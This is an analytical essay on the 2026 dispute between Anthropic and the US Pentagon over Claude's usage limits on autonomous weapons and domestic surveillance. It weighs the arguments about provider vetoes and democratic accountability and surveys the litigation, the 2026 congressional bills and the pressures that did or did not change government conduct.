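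The provider's home government can also help or hinder a foreign state. US officials pressed Britain to back down over Apple, and even Carmichael and colleagues recorded the complaint that the Home Office had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress. The US government can also stop a company from serving a foreign customer. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court, but European governments took this as a warning. A Nimbus-style waiver would not help here, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government's sanctions or export controls.

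States that distrust foreign providers look for substitutes. Israel has the most generous known waiver, yet its AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centers, according to The Jerusalem Post. France can turn to Mistral, and any state can download an open-weight model. China has little choice but to find substitutes, because Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. One reason Anthropic gave was China's laws on cooperation with intelligence agencies, so in this case a duty to assist the state helped make a foreign model harder to get.

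## The dispute over who should set the limits

The laws on purchasing, exclusion and seizure determine what a government can do to a provider that restricts its model. They leave open whether the provider or the government should decide what the military may do with AI.

The US government argues that officials who answer to voters should make military decisions, that a provider's usage restriction acts as a veto over those decisions, and that a state cannot depend on a supplier with a veto. If all three claims are true, a company that wants to sell to the military should accept every lawful use. Anthropic agrees with the first claim but disputes the rest.

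### Military decisions and elected officials

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made the fullest public case for the government. Thayer, one of its senior fellows, argued that a company whose product the military has come to rely on should not keep a "private veto over lawful operations." Once a company sells to the military, units build their plans around its product and its limits affect operations, whereas a company that never sells leaves commanders no worse off than before.

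The fear has some basis. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused because he thought SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right, but he held no elected office, so voters could not have removed him over the decision.

Amodei wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." He disagreed about whether refusing to supply a tool for one purpose is a military decision. Other companies also refuse to supply governments for particular purposes. Since 2016, the drugmaker Pfizer has barred sales of its products for executions. Legislatures and courts still decide whether to execute prisoners, and several states have turned to other drugs, suppliers or methods. Supporters of the death penalty objected to such refusals much as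 Hegseth did. In 2015, Justice Samuel Alito spoke of a "guerrilla war against the death penalty."

Anthropic also argued that it knew its product's weaknesses better than the customer did. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

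The government can reply that the Pentagon tests its own weapons and accepts the risk when they fail, so it could read Anthropic's warning about reliability and decide for itself. This is a good reply to the argument from reliability, though it ignores the civilians who would bear much of the risk. It is less relevant to surveillance, where many people worry that Claude would work too well. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values," a moral reason for refusing that does not depend on test results.

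Critics can also question how much control voters have, since voters cannot punish officials for a classified program they have never heard of. The government's best answer is that members of Congress oversee some of these programs in secret, and that even weakly accountable officials answer to the public more than a company's executives do.

### Whether a contract term is a veto

The government's most concrete evidence of a veto is Michael's claim that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. His March 2 memorandum mentioned only an "approval role," and he first described the conversation behind it in a court declaration on March 24.

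This is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve operations. Michael was defending a decision based on his own memorandum, and he was describing a meeting held more than three months earlier, on December 4. The two sides exchanged emails and draft contract language from that day until March 4, and Judge Lin found no sign in the record that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

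But suppose Michael's account of the meeting is accurate. Hundreds of drones attack a base, and its commander wants Claude to choose targets faster than officers can. Under Anthropic's terms, the commander would have to do without Claude or telephone the company. Offering exceptions is more generous than a flat ban, but it fits the description of a veto better. A commander can plan around a flat ban months ahead, whereas granting an exception during an attack requires someone at Anthropic to judge a particular operation within minutes, probably with little information.

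So the accountability argument is much stronger against exceptions that a provider grants on request than against fixed limits. A provider could avoid most of the problem by writing the exceptions into the contract, such as one allowing autonomous defense against incoming missiles and drones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already has looser rules for such defenses.

The usual objection to the veto claim is that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its limits. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the Pentagon's threats, doubted such limits for that reason. Adam Conner called Anthropic's position admirable in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), but wrote that usage policies were "unlikely to succeed" in restraining a government. He thought Anthropic's ability to monitor classified use was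 almost certainly very limited.

The government can answer that officials who honor contracts would still obey the clause, and that a provider hosting its own model, as OpenAI does, could cut off service.

Neither side seems to have expected the two limits to block a planned Pentagon operation. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a story carried by Newswav. Conner noted that the Pentagon had not explained why it objected to a ban on something it considered illegal. It may have objected because a contractual ban gives the company a say in what counts as surveillance.

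### Dependence on the supplier

Hegseth himself weakened the claim about dependence when he told Anthropic at the February 24 meeting that he had many other vendors. The Pentagon then replaced Claude in about seven months.

The government has two serious replies. The first is that seven months is a long time during a war, and some models have no close substitute, as the NSA found with Mythos. The second is that only a few companies can build leading models, so if they all adopted Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon could not buy one without them. The government would then depend on its suppliers' consent for a whole category of weapons.

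These replies support having the Pentagon sign contracts with more than one developer, secure the right to keep a delivered copy, or require long notice before a supplier leaves. But they are no reason for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop using Claude. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, agreed that the state has no obligation to "bankroll any particular business model," but objected to officials blacklisting the company across the government.

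Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute also warned that if Washington forces an American developer to change its terms by threatening to blacklist it, other countries may use similar threats to make their own demands. Israel had already obtained a broad waiver from Google and Amazon by contract, without such a threat, so governments do want these concessions.

### Whether the law is enough

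A rule of "any lawful use" gives voters control only to the extent that the law reflects what they or their representatives decided. Amodei objected that the law predates what AI makes possible. For example, Congress has not prohibited agencies from analyzing purchased records with AI, but it has never voted to allow it either.

The government can reply that nobody voted for Anthropic's rules either. Another company might fill the same gap differently, perhaps by refusing to help with border enforcement or the defense of Taiwan, and the country's military policy would then vary with its suppliers' opinions. A company that thinks the law is out of date can try to change it, as Anthropic also does, partly by funding a political group that supports AI regulation.

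Both objections are sound, and together they are an argument for new legislation. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI because neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic was the right body to write them. He thought that if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would never have made his threat. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic's petition in the D.C. Circuit.

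Some people who oversee the military or have served in it agree that rules are missing. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that they had "really no guidelines" and that both parties were to blame. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, said that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

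Legislation would not necessarily end the dispute. Congress might authorize weapons that a provider considers unreliable. The provider could then no longer object that the law did not address these weapons, but it might still refuse to sell, and the government would have a stronger democratic case for overriding the refusal.

### The bills of 2026

Senate Democrats began drafting limits within two weeks of the ban on Anthropic, according to Axios (*Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). Slotkin introduced the first bill on March 17, and it had made no progress by May (congress.wiki, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, 2026). Adam Schiff of California followed with a bill that Gizmodo described as giving human commanders the final say. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York announced hers on June 2 with no cosponsors. Her office told Defense One that she would offer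 parts of it as amendments to the annual defense authorization act (*New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026).

That act was the most promising route because Congress passes a new version of it every year. On June 8 two senior Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, introduced a bill that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee largely accepted into its draft. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to the Arms Control Association.

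| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment, unless the secretary of defense personally signs a waiver | No monitoring of people in the US without an individual legal basis |
| Schiff, Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | A human commander has the final say, and the military records how it selected targets | Bans some uses of AI in mass surveillance |
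| Gillibrand, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Bars most fully autonomous weapons | Bars AI surveillance of Americans |
| Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense act | Allowed, with human judgment, testing and a way for operators to intervene | Less specific than the other Democratic proposals |

All four would also keep AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting and require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI (MeriTalk).

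The Senate committee's draft is the closest to becoming law and the most favorable to the Pentagon. It would direct the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. It does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment," but it would require that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and that the system keep records of its target data and logic. A Pentagon testing office would have to check these weapons under realistic conditions, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

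The record-keeping may matter more than the phrase about judgment. Small Wars Journal (2026) relayed an analysis that attributed the strike on the Iranian school to an outdated database, which still listed the site as part of a military compound. An officer who used the same database to approve a target would probably make the same mistake. Records of the data, and the committee's proposed repository of incidents, would at least help investigators find the cause.

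Under the Senate draft, Anthropic could still end up refusing a lawful use. The Pentagon could let a weapon that passed its tests and reviews choose human targets, which the company's limit forbids. Slotkin's bill would also leave the decision to the secretary of defense, who could sign a waiver. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI.

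The House Armed Services Committee separately approved a defense bill on June 4, after heated debates about the Iran war and other matters (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies had asked both committees to guarantee that members of the armed forces make the final decision to use lethal autonomous weapons. They cited Vice President JD Vance, who had just said that humans must make life-and-death decisions.

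By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's was still the committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Just Security had thought it increasingly likely that the act would include substantive rules on military AI. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include them. The act had not become law by the first week of December.

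Congress seems to have paid much less attention to blacklisting. As their sponsors and the press have described them, these bills restrict what the Pentagon does with AI, and none would change how it may treat a company that refuses to supply it. The September renewal of the Defense Production Act did not address the question either. Congress could address it directly by amending section 4713 so that openly stated license terms cannot make a company a supply-chain risk. Otherwise, the issue stays with the courts. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

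### Which pressures changed the government's conduct

The government's need for Anthropic's models had the clearest effect. On February 27 Trump wrote of the company's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." By April, however, the White House was preparing to let agencies use Mythos. NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Claude after Trump's order, reportedly began using Mythos. Officials made an exception for one product they wanted but still excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work.

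Public criticism of OpenAI probably had an effect too. Claude's mobile app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in the weekend after the ban, while OpenAI faced a backlash over its new Pentagon contract. On March 2 OpenAI announced the added term against tracking Americans with purchased data. The Pentagon had therefore accepted a surveillance restriction from one company three days after banning another that had insisted on one. The two sides have not published their negotiations, so the backlash may not have been the only reason for the new term. But the timing suggests that customers can influence government contracts by pressuring a provider the government wants to keep.

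Companies that sell to civilian agencies also had some success, since the General Services Administration dropped its broadest license terms after they objected. The Pentagon did not give way to similar complaints. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups told the D.C. Circuit that their members were studying social media posts to work out whether they had to redesign their products. The groups warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk.

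According to the docket in Clearinghouse, briefs supporting Anthropic also came from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief on the other side. The number of briefs has little bearing on the legal question, and some of the signatories had commercial interests. The retired officers' support is harder to dismiss because they had little to gain and knew what commanders need from suppliers. So is that of the OpenAI and Google employees, who had an obvious financial reason to stay quiet.

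None of this visibly changed the Pentagon's position. Most of the briefs arrived in March and April, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. The D.C. Circuit accepted eight of them on April 8 in the same order that refused to suspend the exclusion. In September its majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outside briefs may have helped more in California, where Judge Lin cited one as evidence that the measures would discourage professional debate.

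Investors had no visible influence either. A group that included the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief for Anthropic. In February, Conner feared that the designation could ruin the company's plans to go public, but Anthropic was still pursuing the offering in November, when it amended its registration papers. Judge Lin's injunction had limited the commercial damage by then, so the case is a poor test of how investors would react to a ban that stayed in force.

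Opinion polls do not appear to have changed any official decision in the dispute. They would also be hard to interpret. Many people who oppose "killer robots" would probably oppose letting a software company overrule the army too, so the results would depend heavily on which of the two a pollster asked about.

Pressure from Congress has had little effect so far. Trump issued his memorandum against suppliers' vetoes on June 5, the same week that Gillibrand announced her bill. In August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*), and in September the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist.

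The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 could change this, since the main sponsors of all these bills are Democrats. The party that controls a chamber chooses its committee chairs, who can call hearings and, under their committees' rules, demand documents about the exclusion. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Trump can also veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which Congress achieved in January 2021 when he vetoed a defense authorization act. A month after the election, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was still in force.
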